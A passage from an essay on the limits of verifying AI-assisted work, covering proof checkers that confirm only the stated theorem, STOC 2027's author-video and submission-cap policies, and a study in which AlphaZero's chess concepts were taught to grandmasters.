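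A checker also confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Getting the statement right can be difficult, and AlphaProof's training included many mistranslated problems. Even a correct statement may not be the one people care about most. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). A computer can check both theorems, but that doesn't establish which matters more for understanding real fluids.

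A successful check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The conference still had 1,665 submissions on its public list in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

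An explanation of a checked proof can help people decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted and whether they can use the proof's ideas elsewhere, though it can't make the proof more correct. Most other work has no checker, and experts can judge a new method much better if they understand it.

### Teaching experts to recognise new ideas

Experts can learn to recognise ideas they would previously have missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that might be new to people. They used positions illustrating each concept, along with AlphaZero's solutions, to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. After studying the examples, all four got better at solving positions of this kind. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes such knowledge as often hard to extract and possibly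 hard for people to learn.

With only four players, all of them would have improved about 6 percent of the time even if each had been as likely to get worse as to get better. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with unusual positions. But it is impressive that players this strong had anything left to learn from AlphaZero's examples. A commentator who had studied AlphaGo's games in the same way might have been slower to call its 37th move a mistake.

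The grandmasters were learning from a program that had proved its strength by winning, and they could test an unfamiliar idea by playing on from the position. An analyst who learned a new way of valuing companies from an AI system might wait years to find out whether it worked. Until then, the analyst would have trouble telling whether the new method was better or they had been persuaded to accept a worse one.
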